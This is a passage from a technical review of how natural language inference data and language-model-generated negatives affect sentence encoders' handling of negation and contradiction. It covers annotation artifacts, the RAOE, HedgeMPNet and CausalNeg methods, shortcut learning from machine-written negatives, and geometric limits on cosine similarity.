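Some of these contradictions teach an encoder little more than random negatives do. In *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) list an NLI triple in which the anchor is a man falling off a surfboard in the ocean, the positive is "Man is outside" and the negative is "The man is at church". An encoder can reject the church sentence by topic. Bagad and Zisserman argue that ordinary NLI contradictions are too coarse for telling apart videos of opposite actions, such as opening and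 closing a door.

They also used the language model Qwen3 to find contradictions that explicitly deny something in the anchor, with words such as "not", "no" or "nobody". They found 79,595 in 275,000 triples, or 29 per cent. Since at most about 7 per cent of SNLI's contradictions can contain a negation, most of these must come from MultiNLI.

The 29 per cent is a rough guide to how many of the contradictions are opposites. It leaves out opposites without a negative word, such as "Hillary must be there" as a contradiction of "Hillary cannot be there!" It also includes some contradictions that have a negative word but are not exact opposites, such as "The vendor has nothing left" for a vendor with a table full of hats, dolls and jewellery.

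Bagad and Zisserman then trained a video and text model on 20,000 triples, about 1,000 of them chosen from these explicit denials. Before training, the right video was among the top five results for 25.6 per cent of ordinary queries and 18.9 per cent of queries with a negation. Afterwards the figures were 65.1 and 65.0 per cent. The other 19,000 triples may have helped narrow the gap, since they included ordinary NLI contradictions and pairs of opposite actions.

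The number of loose contradictions may also explain why human-written contradictions raised SimCSE's score, whereas using rule-made negations as ordinary negatives lowered SNCSE's average STS score by almost four points. A sentence and its negated copy tend to get fairly high similarity ratings, so pushing them far apart conflicts with the ratings in a way that separating the man at church from the man on the surfboard does not.

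### Can an encoder spot a contradiction without the premise?

Workers who have to write many false sentences quickly tend to reuse the same tricks. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how far these tricks reveal the label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label from the hypothesis without the premise. It was right for 67.0 per cent of SNLI test examples. On MultiNLI, it was right for 53.9 per cent of test examples from the same genres as the training data and 52.3 per cent of those from other genres. Always choosing the most common label would be right about 35 per cent of the time.

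Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of a contradiction. So are "sleeping", because it is an easy way to contradict any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Entailments rarely contain negative words. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 are entailments with one of those four negative words.

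The SimCSE loss gives an encoder a reason to learn these cues. About half of an anchor's candidates are contradictions, and none of them is ever the right answer. Suppose the encoder adds a component of size c in one fixed direction to the embedding of every sentence that looks like a contradiction, and the same component in the opposite direction to every other sentence. If the rest of each embedding has a cosine of a with the rest of the anchor's, the two similarities are

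positive: (1 − c²)a + c²

contradiction: (1 − c²)a − c²

The positive's similarity is now higher than the contradiction's by 2c², even though the encoder has not compared the meanings. With c = 0.2, the difference is 0.08. At a temperature of 0.05, this makes the positive's softmax term exp(1.6), or about five, times as large as the contradiction's. An encoder could therefore lower its loss considerably with a small "sounds like a contradiction" component.

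NLI-trained encoders may well use the cues to some extent, but they must also have learned something about how the two sentences relate. None of the five strongest cues for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2 per cent of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6 per cent of MultiNLI's. An encoder that only penalized negative words also wouldn't become more sensitive to antonyms, whereas the NLI-trained encoders did in HEROS. And it would do badly on SemAntoNeg, where the right match often contains an added "not", yet NLI-trained encoders scored far above chance there.

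Removing the cues after collection is difficult. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the three labels, or flagging overused tricks while people are still writing the examples.

### RAOE adds graded similarity scores

Zhou, Huang and Miao (2025), in *Rank-Awareness and Angular Constraints*, see a different problem with NLI data. The three labels are coarse, whereas similarity is a matter of degree, and SimCSE discards the neutral pairs. Their method, RAOE, keeps all 941,581 pairs and scores the similarity of each by averaging the cosines from two strong existing encoders, which act as teachers. RAOE then adds two losses together.

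The ranking loss trains the new encoder to put pairs in the same order as the teachers. If cᵢ is the new encoder's cosine for pair i, then

L_rank = log( 1 + Σ exp((cᵢ − cⱼ)/τ) )

The sum includes every two pairs i and j in the batch where the teachers rank j as more similar than i by more than a set number of places (2 for BERT). The loss is large if the new encoder gives i the higher cosine similarity.

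The angular loss has the same form but uses the angle θ between the two embeddings in a pair:

L_angle = log( 1 + Σ exp((θⱼ − θᵢ)/τ) )

It also uses the labels, ranking entailments as most similar, then neutral pairs, then contradictions. The sum includes pairs i and j only if the labels and the teachers' scores both rank pair i as less similar than pair j.

This design is risky for opposites. Suppose the teachers give the committee's approval and rejection a cosine of 0.90, and the approval and its paraphrase 0.80. The label for the rejection is correct, but it conflicts with these scores, so the angular loss excludes the comparison. The ranking loss very likely still trains the new encoder to place the rejection closer than the paraphrase. RAOE would therefore pass on the teachers' mistake in the case where the human label is most useful.

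Zhou and colleagues note that some contradictions have higher similarity scores than some entailments, and treat this as a weakness of the labels. The fault could equally lie with the teacher models, which may not detect every reversal of meaning.

The table shows the average over the seven STS tests for encoders that start from BERT.

| Training | Average STS score |
|---|---|
| SimCSE | 81.57 |
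| RAOE | 85.11 |
| RAOE without neutral pairs | 84.64 |
| Ranking loss only | 84.31 |
| Angular loss only | 84.02 |
| Angular loss selects by teachers' scores only | 84.30 |
| Angular loss selects by labels only | 76.79 |

The ranking loss doesn't use the NLI labels, yet on its own it provides 2.74 points of RAOE's 3.54-point lead over SimCSE. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the teachers, which score 87.12 and 87.79. An encoder trained to reproduce similarities from the teachers' embeddings scored 84.76, though each training step took four times as long.

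Neutral pairs improve RAOE's score by 0.47 points. When Zhou and colleagues added them to SimCSE as hard negatives, the average score rose by only 0.04. Neutral pairs lowered the score of AnglE, an earlier method that also trains on angles, by 0.95.

Relying on the labels alone lowered the score by 8.32 points, which Zhou and colleagues take as proof that the labels are misleading. But the score could also have dropped because STS tests penalize pushing contradictory sentences too far apart. Zhou and colleagues did not test negation or antonyms separately, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

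RAOE also raised the average on MTEB, a set of 56 varied tasks, from SimCSE's 48.72 to 51.25. Further training on STS-B's own training data raised the STS average to 88.17 but lowered the MTEB score to 47.62, below SimCSE's. Fitting an encoder more closely to human similarity ratings can evidently make it worse at other tasks.

### Limits of size, language and subject

How many human-written examples an encoder needs depends on the method it is compared with. *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2022) trained supervised SimCSE on subsets of the NLI data. With about 30,000 examples, SimCSE only matched a method that uses images and no labelled sentence pairs. Quality also matters, since randomly deleting about 40 per cent of the words made supervised SimCSE worse than that method even with the full dataset. More data does not always help. When Gao and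 colleagues added 52,000 pairs from ANLI, another NLI dataset, the STS-B score fell from 86.2 to 85.0. A small set may be enough for large models that have already had extensive training. Bagad and Zisserman varied their training set from 5,000 to 200,000 triples and saw no significant change in how well the model distinguished opposite actions.

SNLI and MultiNLI are both in English. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which builds NLI data for Hebrew, estimates that experts need months to annotate a new corpus. Converting existing Hebrew datasets into NLI pairs takes days, but requires suitable labelled data, a sentence encoder and a language model fluent in the language. Many languages have few such resources.

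Specialized subjects have similar problems. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) finds that the hypotheses in a clinical NLI dataset also reveal their labels. A classifier given just the hypotheses recognized 72.8 per cent of the contradictions but only 53.8 per cent of the entailments. For mathematics, the corpus in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) has 279 pairs, including 93 contradictions, which is enough for a small test but far too few to train an encoder.

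## Can language models write the missing opposites?

Language models can write opposites in bulk, and training an encoder on them can make it much better at detecting negation. In the best-documented case, the encoder also became worse at ordinary search. Some generated negatives fail completely as training data, apparently because the encoder learns to recognize machine-written text instead of comparing meanings.

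To make the data, a program gives the language model a sentence, such as "The committee approved the plan", and asks for one sentence that means the same and another that means the opposite. Training uses the first answer as the positive and the second as a hard negative. A capable model can find the main claim in a long sentence and reverse it, which editing rules often fail to do.

### Generated NLI triples

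The first experiments imitated the human-written NLI data. Sato, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sentence Embeddings with Automatic Generation of Training Data Using Few-shot Examples*, gave Wikipedia sentences to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small open language model. For each sentence, they asked the model to write one that follows logically from it and one that contradicts it. A classifier trained on MultiNLI then checked the labels.

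| Examples in the prompt | Entailments confirmed | Contradictions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 90.1% |
| 1 | 62.7% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 94.1% |
| 20 | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Human-written NLI data | 92.9% | 94.1% |

Without examples, the model was far better at writing a sentence that contradicts a given one than at writing one that follows from it. The figures for contradictions may overstate this ability, though, because a classifier trained on MultiNLI can recognize many contradictions by their style alone.

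Sato and colleagues used the triples to turn LLaMA-2-7B into an encoder. The best version averaged 82.71 on the seven STS tests, about ten points more than without the training but two to three points less than with human-written NLI data. Splitting 20 examples into four sets of five and using one set per prompt worked consistently better than putting all 20 into every prompt. The longer prompt produced more accurate labels, so the shorter prompts probably did better because they produced more varied sentences.

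Variety also seemed important in SynCSE, the ChatGPT-based method that Zhang, Lan and He (2023) introduced in *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch*. For each sentence, their program picks one of four wordings of the prompt and five of 18 examples. RoBERTa trained with SynCSE, using anchor sentences from the human-written NLI data, averaged 81.94 on STS. SimCSE trained on the human-written pairs had a published score of 82.52 and scored 82.04 when they reran it.

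In a smaller experiment, ChatGPT also wrote the anchors. Using the same prompt and examples throughout, without specifying topics, lowered the average from 79.27 to 70.31. This made both the anchors and the negatives more uniform, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety in the negatives matters. Many of the negatives probably aren't opposites, since the prompts also allow a "different" or "alternate" meaning.

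Other researchers got worse results from a similar language model. In *Capturing the Relationship Between Sentence Triplets for LLM and Human-Generated Texts*, An, Waheed and Thorne (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write positives and negatives for NLI sentences. BERT scored 76.66 on STS after training on these and 80.52 after training on human-written ones. The generated positives repeated more of the anchor's words than the human-written ones did, and GPT-3.5 classified more of the generated negatives as describing things that couldn't happen in real life.

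All three studies relied mainly on STS, which barely tests whether an encoder detects when a sentence's meaning is reversed. Their results show that generated triples can replace most of the human-written data when the goal is a good STS score, but not that the encoders learned to distinguish opposite meanings.

### Four negations and two hedges for each sentence

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) set out to improve the handling of negation itself. They took 50,000 anchors from an existing set of negation triples, which drew on SNLI, MultiNLI, photo captions, news and Simple Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 then wrote four negations of each anchor, following categories from a standard grammar of English. For a caption about a yellow and black plane flying in a blue sky, it produced these:

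- Verbal negation puts "not" with the verb, as in a plane that "is not flying".
- Absolute negation uses a word such as "no" or "nobody", as in "There is no yellow and black plane".
- Affixal negation uses a prefix or suffix, as in "The non-flying plane".
- Lexical negation replaces the main verb with an antonym or a negative word, as in "The yellow plane is grounded".

The categories sometimes overlap. The sentence about the non-flying plane also says that it "is not in the clouds". But the last kind is a useful addition to the output of SNCSE's rules because it contains no negative word.

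GPT-3.5 wrote two positives for each anchor, both hedged versions that make the same claim with less certainty. One hedges with a single word, such as "reportedly", and the other with a phrase, such as "not entirely clear". When prompted without a specific hedge, GPT-3.5 kept using the same few, so the researchers put a random one into each prompt from a list of 134 words and 45 phrases found in peer reviews.

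A hedge doesn't mean quite the same thing as the anchor. "The committee probably approved the plan" leaves open that the committee rejected it. Truong and colleagues assume only that a hedge is closer in meaning to the anchor than a negation like "The committee did not approve the plan" is, which seems reasonable for "probably". But their list of hedging words also includes "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible". If GPT-3.5 wrote that the committee is unlikely to have approved the plan, training would pull a near-opposite towards the anchor. They don't report how often GPT-3.5 wrote such sentences.

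A filter removed generated sentences that differed from the anchor by more than 60 character edits, or roughly ten words. One rejected example shortened a report of 400 deaths, which Mexican officials disputed, to "400 were not dead". That doesn't contradict the report, which already said the number was disputed. But the filter measures only how much the text changed, so it would let through a small edit with the same fault.

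About 31,000 anchors remained. Combining its four negations with its two hedges gives each anchor eight triples, for a total of 248,000. The dataset is called HedgeTriple.

### What HedgeMPNet gained and lost

Truong and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 with a standard contrastive loss to create HedgeMPNet. They compared it with two encoders trained on simpler negations, Jina and NegMPNet. Jina starts from a different network and was trained on about 50,000 triples with negations written by GPT-3.5. NegMPNet starts from the same encoder as HedgeMPNet and was trained on about 80,000 pairs.

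| Test | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Jina | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR | 69.3 | 57.4 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT | 34.9 | 30.6 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| M3-Counterfactual | 16.2 | 41.9 | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| MTEB, search | 43.1 | 44.8 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| MTEB, STS | 80.3 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| MTEB, all 56 tasks | 58.8 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

CANNOT compares an encoder's cosine similarities with similarity ratings for translations, where a missing or added negation is a common error. NegMPNet leads on this test because it was trained on another part of the same dataset. M3-Counterfactual uses altered statements from medical papers and tests whether an encoder scores hedged versions above negated ones. HedgeMPNet was trained to produce this order, so its gain on that test is weaker evidence than its gain on NevIR.

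HedgeMPNet is the size of BERT, yet on NevIR it slightly outscored the much larger GritLM, which led the single-embedding systems in the earlier comparison. Fine-tuning on NevIR's own training set had produced a higher score but no improvement on ExcluIR. HedgeMPNet improved on both tests without training on either, although its gain on ExcluIR was small. It therefore seems to have learned something about negation that isn't specific to one dataset.

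One hand-picked example suggests that fine-tuning did more than penalize negation words. For the anchor "Global warming is real", it lowered the cosine similarity of "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39 and raised that of "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85. A rule against negation words would have got both cases wrong, because the hoax sentence has none and the other contains "no".

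The MTEB average fell by only 1.7 points, but search scores fell by 7.4 points and clustering scores by 6.8. Better classification, particularly of positive and negative reviews, partly offset these and other losses in the average. Training on more triples increased both the gains on negation and the losses on general tasks, and Truong and colleagues judged about 150,000 triples to be the best compromise.

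They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that reads both documents together, to detect whether two sentences have opposite meanings. Its NevIR score rose from 74.0 to 78.1, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 67.1 per cent. Most of the new mistakes were wrong calculations in otherwise correct equations.

### Does variety matter more than quantity?

Truong and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity, because HedgeMPNet beat Jina and NegMPNet on average when trained on similar amounts of data. This is suggestive, but the encoders also differ in other ways. Jina has a different base network, NegMPNet's sentences come from other datasets, and neither was trained on hedges. A direct test would be to train one encoder on four kinds of negation and another on the same number of verbal negations of the same anchors.

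Another of their experiments comes somewhat closer to this test. They replaced either the hedges or the new negations with the corresponding sentences from the older dataset. The second column of numbers averages the four negation tests, and the last column comes from a smaller selection of MTEB tasks.

| Positives | Negatives | NevIR | Negation average | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No further training | 8.1 | 32.1 | 48.5 |
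| Older dataset | Four kinds of negation | 35.7 | 55.0 | 30.9 |
| Hedges | Older dataset | 9.8 | 30.3 | 48.8 |
| Hedges | Four kinds of negation | 40.6 | 54.2 | 34.6 |

The new negations provide nearly all of the improvement. Adding hedges raises the NevIR score further and recovers some of the lost search performance, but it doesn't improve the negation average. The last two rows are the most relevant to variety because both use hedges as positives. If the older negatives were the simple negations used to train Jina, as the description suggests, replacing them with four kinds of negation raised NevIR from 9.8 to 40.6. The number of triples may also have changed, so even this comparison doesn't settle whether variety caused the increase.

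### Negatives graded by difficulty

A language model can also write several negatives of different difficulty. Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Matters*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 for four negatives per query, ordered from most to least similar. Their main example asks for the Latin name of sodium, which is natrium:

1. The hardest negative gives the name as kalium, which is potassium's.
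2. The next invents the symbol "Sod".
3. The third gives the Latin name of hydrogen.
4. The easiest discusses sodium in cooking.

The first two passages conflict with the correct answer, while the one about cooking is compatible with it. None is an opposite of the anchor, because the anchor is a question. The prompt for search data specifies passages that are less useful than the positive, and these don't have to contradict it.

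To check the grading, Pan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each negative and its query, using an encoder that had never trained on the generated data. The four levels averaged 0.881, 0.857, 0.845 and 0.793, which is the intended order, though the middle two differed little.

The model trained on the easiest negatives first and moved to a harder level after each quarter of training. On a selection of MTEB tasks, this worked better than the reverse order, a random order or any single level. Among the single levels, the middle two did best. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model learns too little from very easy negatives and has difficulty telling very hard ones from positives early in training.

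The effect may not come from how strongly each negative is pushed away. The paper gives a temperature of 1, at which a negative with a similarity of 0.881 gets only 9 per cent more push than one at 0.793. At the more usual temperature of 0.05, it would get nearly six times as much. If the reported temperature is correct, the order must matter mainly because of what the negatives contain.

Pan and colleagues' encoder, based on the language model Mistral-7B, averaged 64.5 on MTEB when trained only on synthetic data. An earlier Mistral-based encoder, trained on data that took the same number of tokens to generate, averaged 63.1. This lead can't be attributed entirely to the graded negatives, because Pan and colleagues also changed the pooling. In a separate test, their new pooling method scored 65.87, compared with 65.41 for averaging and 64.97 for using the last token.

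### Generated negatives can ruin a search encoder

The strongest evidence against using generated negatives carelessly comes from *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, which studies search rather than sentence similarity. Its anchors are queries, its positives are passages that answer them, and its negatives only have to fail as answers. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with different negatives on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The scores are NDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they are highest when the relevant passages come first among the top ten results.

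| Negatives for each query | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chinese MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 76.70 | 53.56 | 54.49 | 66.48 |
| 15 mined | 77.15 | 56.75 | 55.88 | 68.82 |
| Generated only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.00 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated | 74.33 | 53.16 | 55.39 | 69.31 |
| CausalNeg, with the same numbers | 78.17 | 59.02 | 57.23 | 71.78 |

CausalNeg is the paper's own method. The generated negatives in the two rows above it came from a more ordinary prompt, which gave a strong language model the query and its positive. Adding three of these generated negatives to 15 mined ones lowered the score on three of the four datasets.

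Generated negatives alone did far worse than random ones, so the problem can't be that they were too easy. The loss given in the paper compares a query only with its own positive and negatives. Without mined negatives, every human-written passage in the training data was therefore a correct answer. The encoder could reach a very low loss by scoring human-written passages above machine-written ones, whatever the query. That strategy would be useless for searching 100,000 human-written passages, and could easily produce a score of 0.02.

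*Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem on BEIR, a collection of search tests, where models trained on generated negatives scored lower than models trained on negatives mined with a keyword search or a cross-encoder. Using a larger language model didn't reliably help, since the 14-billion-parameter Phi4 often produced better negatives than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The paper attributes the gap between generated and mined negatives to the similarity scores of the generated ones, which varied too little.

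### How an encoder recognizes machine-written text

To find out what was wrong with the negatives, *When Hard Negatives Hurt* embedded queries, positives, mined negatives and generated negatives with an existing encoder and clustered the embeddings. About 24 per cent of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else, and no other type of text formed its own clusters. Repeating the generation changed which queries had such negatives, so the cause was largely the generation process rather than particular queries.

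A language model labelled 88.8 per cent of the sampled clustered passages as containing generic, encyclopedic content, compared with 63.8 per cent of the generated negatives that mixed with other texts. These better negatives more often contained a specific error, such as the wrong person or date. The paper describes the clustered passages inconsistently. The main text calls them vague and unlike the positive, while an appendix calls them close copies with keywords negated. The appendix's description, if correct, would be more worrying for anyone generating opposites.

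The researchers then tracked the softmax share of each negative during training on the mixture. At first, a generated negative had an average share of 0.058, somewhat more than a mined one. By the last measurement, its share had fallen to 0.00004, less than a two-hundredth of a mined negative's. At the temperature of 0.05 used here, a 200-fold difference in share corresponds to a cosine difference of only about 0.27, so the encoder didn't have to push machine-written text very far away to make it almost irrelevant to the loss.

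The paper calls this a source-dependent shortcut, because the encoder can reject a passage by detecting its source. The shortcut resembles the telltale cues in human-written contradictions, except that the cue can be spread across the style of a whole passage. Better content doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. When used alone, negatives from the improved prompt still gave a score of only 0.05 on Natural Questions.

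The mixture scored lower than mined negatives alone, which shows that the generated negatives did harm. The paper argues that this harm continued as training went on, because the generated negatives' gradient grew from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of the mined negatives' gradient while their softmax share collapsed. This is hard to reconcile with InfoNCE, in which the push on a negative is proportional to its share. The researchers may have measured the gradients before weighting them by these shares, in which case the result doesn't show that the generated negatives were still influencing training. The harm could have happened early on, while they still had a large share.

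### Breaking one requirement at a time

CausalNeg's first change is to how the language model writes negatives. It treats relevance as a list of requirements, all of which a passage has to meet:

relevant(q, d) = φ₁(d) ∧ φ₂(d) ∧ … ∧ φ_K(d)

Here q is the query, d is a passage, and φₖ(d) is true if the passage meets requirement k. CausalNeg aims for negatives that fail exactly one requirement, so with five requirements it uses only five of the 31 possible combinations of failures.

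Take the query "When did the finance committee approve the transport plan?" The language model works in two steps:

1. It explains why the positive answers the query and lists the requirements. A suitable passage has to be about the finance committee, the transport plan and the approval, and it has to give a date.
2. It plans how to break each important requirement. It can substitute another entity (the housing committee), move to a neighbouring topic (what the plan contains) or violate a condition such as a time or place (an earlier year's plan).

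With a second prompt, the language model writes one passage per planned change. The prompt includes three mined negatives as style examples and an instruction to rewrite one of them if possible, keeping its imperfections. The new passages were much harder to distinguish from real ones. Only 3 per cent fell into clusters of their own, compared with 24 per cent of the earlier generated negatives, and their average cosine with the query fell from 0.631 to 0.516, close to the mined negatives' 0.529.

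The second change is an extra loss that should stop the encoder from identifying generated negatives by their similarity to the query. For each query, the program applies a softmax to the similarities of all the negatives, giving each a share pᵢ. The extra loss is

L_extra = Σ p̃ᵢ log p̃ᵢ + ( Σ pᵢ − n_gen/n )²

Both sums run over the generated negatives. Here p̃ᵢ is the share of generated negative i, rescaled so that these shares add up to 1, n_gen is the number of generated negatives, and n is the total number of negatives. The first term is the negative of the entropy, so lowering it raises the entropy. The second term is smallest when the generated negatives' combined share equals their fraction of all negatives, which is one sixth with 3 generated and 15 mined negatives.

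For any one query, the entropy term favors equal similarities among the generated negatives, although the paper says it spreads them over a wide range. Three negatives with a similarity of 0.5 each have the highest possible entropy, log 3, or about 1.10. At the paper's usual temperature of 0.1, similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give only 0.83. The useful part may therefore be the second term, which directly counters the collapse in the generated negatives' share.

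On TriviaQA, both changes helped:

| Negatives | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Mined only | 56.75 |
| Mined and ordinary generated | 53.16 |
| With the extra loss only | 57.11 |
| With the new prompts only | 57.61 |
| With both | 59.02 |

Increasing the generated negatives from three to ten per query raised the score to 60.65. The researchers removed both terms of the extra loss at once, so they can't say which one matters. They also used only one base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and larger encoders might be more or less prone to the shortcut.

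### Why do some generated negatives work?

An obvious difference between the successes and the failures is who wrote the positives. In HedgeTriple, GPT-3.5 wrote both the hedges and the negations, so a machine-written style doesn't identify the negative. The same is true of SynCSE and of the triples by Sato and colleagues. In the search experiments, people wrote the positives and a language model wrote the negatives, so style is a reliable cue to which text is the negative.

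Matching the source helps remove the cue, but it doesn't seem essential. The version of HedgeMPNet with positives from the older dataset still scored 35.7 on NevIR. In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, by Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), GPT-5 wrote only the negatives, yet these worked better than mined ones for three of four base models. The average search score rose by 4.2 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B, 2.0 per cent for Gemma-2B and 2.4 per cent for Phi4-3.8B, and fell by 0.8 per cent for Mistral-7B. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

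Khattab and colleagues compared each query with its own generated negative and with the positives of the other queries in the batch. Human-written passages were therefore often wrong answers, so an encoder couldn't reach a low loss just by favouring them. It could still learn to reject the generated negative by its style, but it would have to learn relevance from the rest of the batch. *MOLDCAST* (2026), a method for retrieving contradictions, similarly makes each contradiction compete with the others in its batch.

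GPT-5 also received the query, the positive and a mined negative before writing. Its negatives had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the query, compared with 0.54 for mined negatives and 0.20 for random passages. Two other language models checked a sample and judged 95 to 96 per cent to be on topic without answering the query correctly. So Khattab and colleagues had avoided some of the faults that CausalNeg was designed to fix.

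The kind of edit probably matters too. A negation in HedgeTriple keeps most of the anchor's words, which leaves little room for a language model's own style. A passage written from scratch leaves much more room, though CausalNeg's prompt reduces it by asking the model to rewrite a real passage. Small edits also have telltale signs, such as the word "not", but using four kinds of negation makes each sign less reliable. To check for a remaining shortcut, researchers could give HedgeMPNet paraphrases written by people and by GPT-3.5, matched for word overlap, and see whether it scores the GPT-3.5 ones lower.

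CausalNeg's negatives are also unsuitable as opposites. Its prompt forbids any passage that answers the query, even incorrectly. A passage reporting that the committee rejected the plan would answer the query "Did the committee approve the plan?", so the prompt rules it out. This restriction is sensible for search, but it excludes the sentences that an encoder needs in order to learn about reversed meanings.

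Whether the same training data appears to help can depend on the test. SynCSE's triples raised RoBERTa's STS average by 5.37 points over label-free SimCSE, but the model's average on four tests of ranking search results and duplicate questions fell from 46.95 to 46.74. HedgeMPNet would look like a failure if judged only by its search score, and CausalNeg's better search scores don't measure whether its encoder can tell an approval from a rejection.

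## Can one similarity score record both shared topic and opposed meaning?

A search engine should score a sentence and its opposite as related, while a program that looks for conflicts must distinguish such pairs from pairs that agree. Cosine similarity is a single number, so an encoder has to represent both shared topic and opposed meaning on one scale. Geometry limits how well this can work, though less strictly than it first appears.

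### If contradictions are close together

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity*, argue that training an encoder to put contradictory sentences close together can't work, because closeness is transitive and contradiction isn't. Such an encoder would let a fact-checker search a large collection for every passage that contradicts a new statement, since a vector index returns the nearest vectors. *MOLDCAST* makes the same argument with an example about a town's population. A sentence giving the town 1,200 residents and a paraphrase of it both contradict a sentence giving it 1,400. If contradictory sentences must be close, the first two are both close to the third, and therefore to each other, even though they agree.

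If two vectors of length 1 each have a cosine of at least 1 − ε with a third, each has a squared distance of 2 − 2cos, or at most 2ε, from it. They are then within 2√(2ε) of each other, so

cos(A, B) ≥ 1 − (2√(2ε))²/2 = 1 − 4ε

If a query and its paraphrase each have a cosine of 0.93 with their contradiction, ε is 0.07 and their cosine with each other is at least 0.72. Because this minimum is well below 0.93, an encoder with only these three sentences to place could put the contradiction between the query and the paraphrase, and so rank the contradiction first.

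The plan fails when there are many paraphrases. Take m sentences that say 1,200 and m that say 1,400, and let V₁ and V₂ be each group's average squared distance from its own centre. The average squared distance between sentences from different groups is V₁ + V₂ plus the squared distance between the two centres. Within the groups, the average is (V₁ + V₂) · m/(m − 1). Therefore

average between groups ≥ (m − 1)/m × average within groups

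If two groups of ten paraphrases contradict each other, and the average cosine between paraphrases is 0.80, the average cosine between contradictory sentences can't exceed 0.82. An encoder that has to handle many wordings therefore can't place contradictory sentences noticeably closer together, on average, than paraphrases.

Xu and colleagues trained encoders with contradictions as positives and paraphrases as negatives. GPT-4 had written three paraphrases and three contradictions of each of thousands of passages, and the encoders were tested on retrieving the contradictions given one of the paraphrases. On passages from MS MARCO, training lowered the NDCG@10 of two encoders from 60.0 to 52.7 and from 59.7 to 44.2, and raised a third's from 60.3 to 65.1. After similar training on SNLI, one encoder's average cosine similarity was 0.885 for contradictions and 0.886 for entailments.

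The argument assumes that a sentence has the same vector whether it is the query or a stored passage. Xu and colleagues also tried putting "Not true:" in front of each query, so that a sentence gets a different vector as a query than as a passage. With this prompt in training and testing, the three encoders scored 61.1, 85.8 and 88.1 on the same passages, still using ordinary cosine similarity. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments and rebuttals, all three did worse with the prompt than when trained without it. Xu and colleagues suspect that the prompt taught the encoders to retrieve a certain kind of text rather than text that conflicts with the query.

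### If contradictions are far apart

The other option is to give sentences with opposite meanings opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1. This works for two sentences but not for three that all contradict one another, such as "1,200 residents", "1,400 residents" and "1,600 residents". A vector has only one exact opposite, so if the second and third sentences were both opposite to the first, they would have the same vector.

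To see how far apart n vectors of length 1 can be, suppose every two of them have the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ‖² = n + n(n − 1)c, and hence c ≥ −1/(n − 1)

If three sentences give different population figures for a town, the lowest cosine that every pair can share is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. With 11 sentences the limit is −0.1, and with 101 it is −0.01. If the cosines differ between pairs, the same limit applies to their average. A town could have thousands of different populations, so the average cosine between sentences giving them could be only slightly below zero, which is nearly a right angle. A well-spread encoder also puts unrelated sentences at nearly right angles, so distance would not distinguish a conflicting figure, such as "1,400 residents", from an unrelated sentence, such as "Whales breathe air".

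Sentences that make several claims have the same problem, even if each claim is a simple yes or no. Five independent claims can be true or false in 32 combinations, and any two sentences that describe different combinations contradict each other. With one sentence for each combination, the average cosine over all pairs can't be below −1/31, or about −0.03.

The same bound appears in the theory of contrastive training. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proof that InfoNCE reaches its minimum over a whole training set of n examples when every positive coincides with its anchor and every two different examples have a cosine of −1/(n − 1). The paper also shows that if the average cosine of negative pairs falls below this value, the positives can't all match their anchors perfectly. At that minimum, a rejection of the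 plan and a sentence about whales would be equally far from the approval. Real encoders can only approximate this arrangement, because n vectors need at least n − 1 dimensions to form it. An encoder with 768 dimensions could arrange at most 769 sentences this way.

### Opposites can still go in the middle

Neither limit prevents an encoder from ranking an opposite below a paraphrase and above an unrelated sentence. Suppose that t is a direction for the topic of the committee and its plan, s is a direction at right angles to it for the outcome, and b is the weight on the outcome:

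approval = √(1 − b²) t + b s

rejection = √(1 − b²) t − b s

The cosine between the approval and the rejection is (1 − b²) − b² = 1 − 2b². With b² = 0.1, the rejection scores 0.8, a perfect paraphrase of the approval scores 1, and the whale sentence scores about 0. Human raters also usually score contradictions between paraphrases and unrelated sentences. The rejection would score below the whale sentence only if more than half of the squared length encoded the outcome, which would leave less for the topic.

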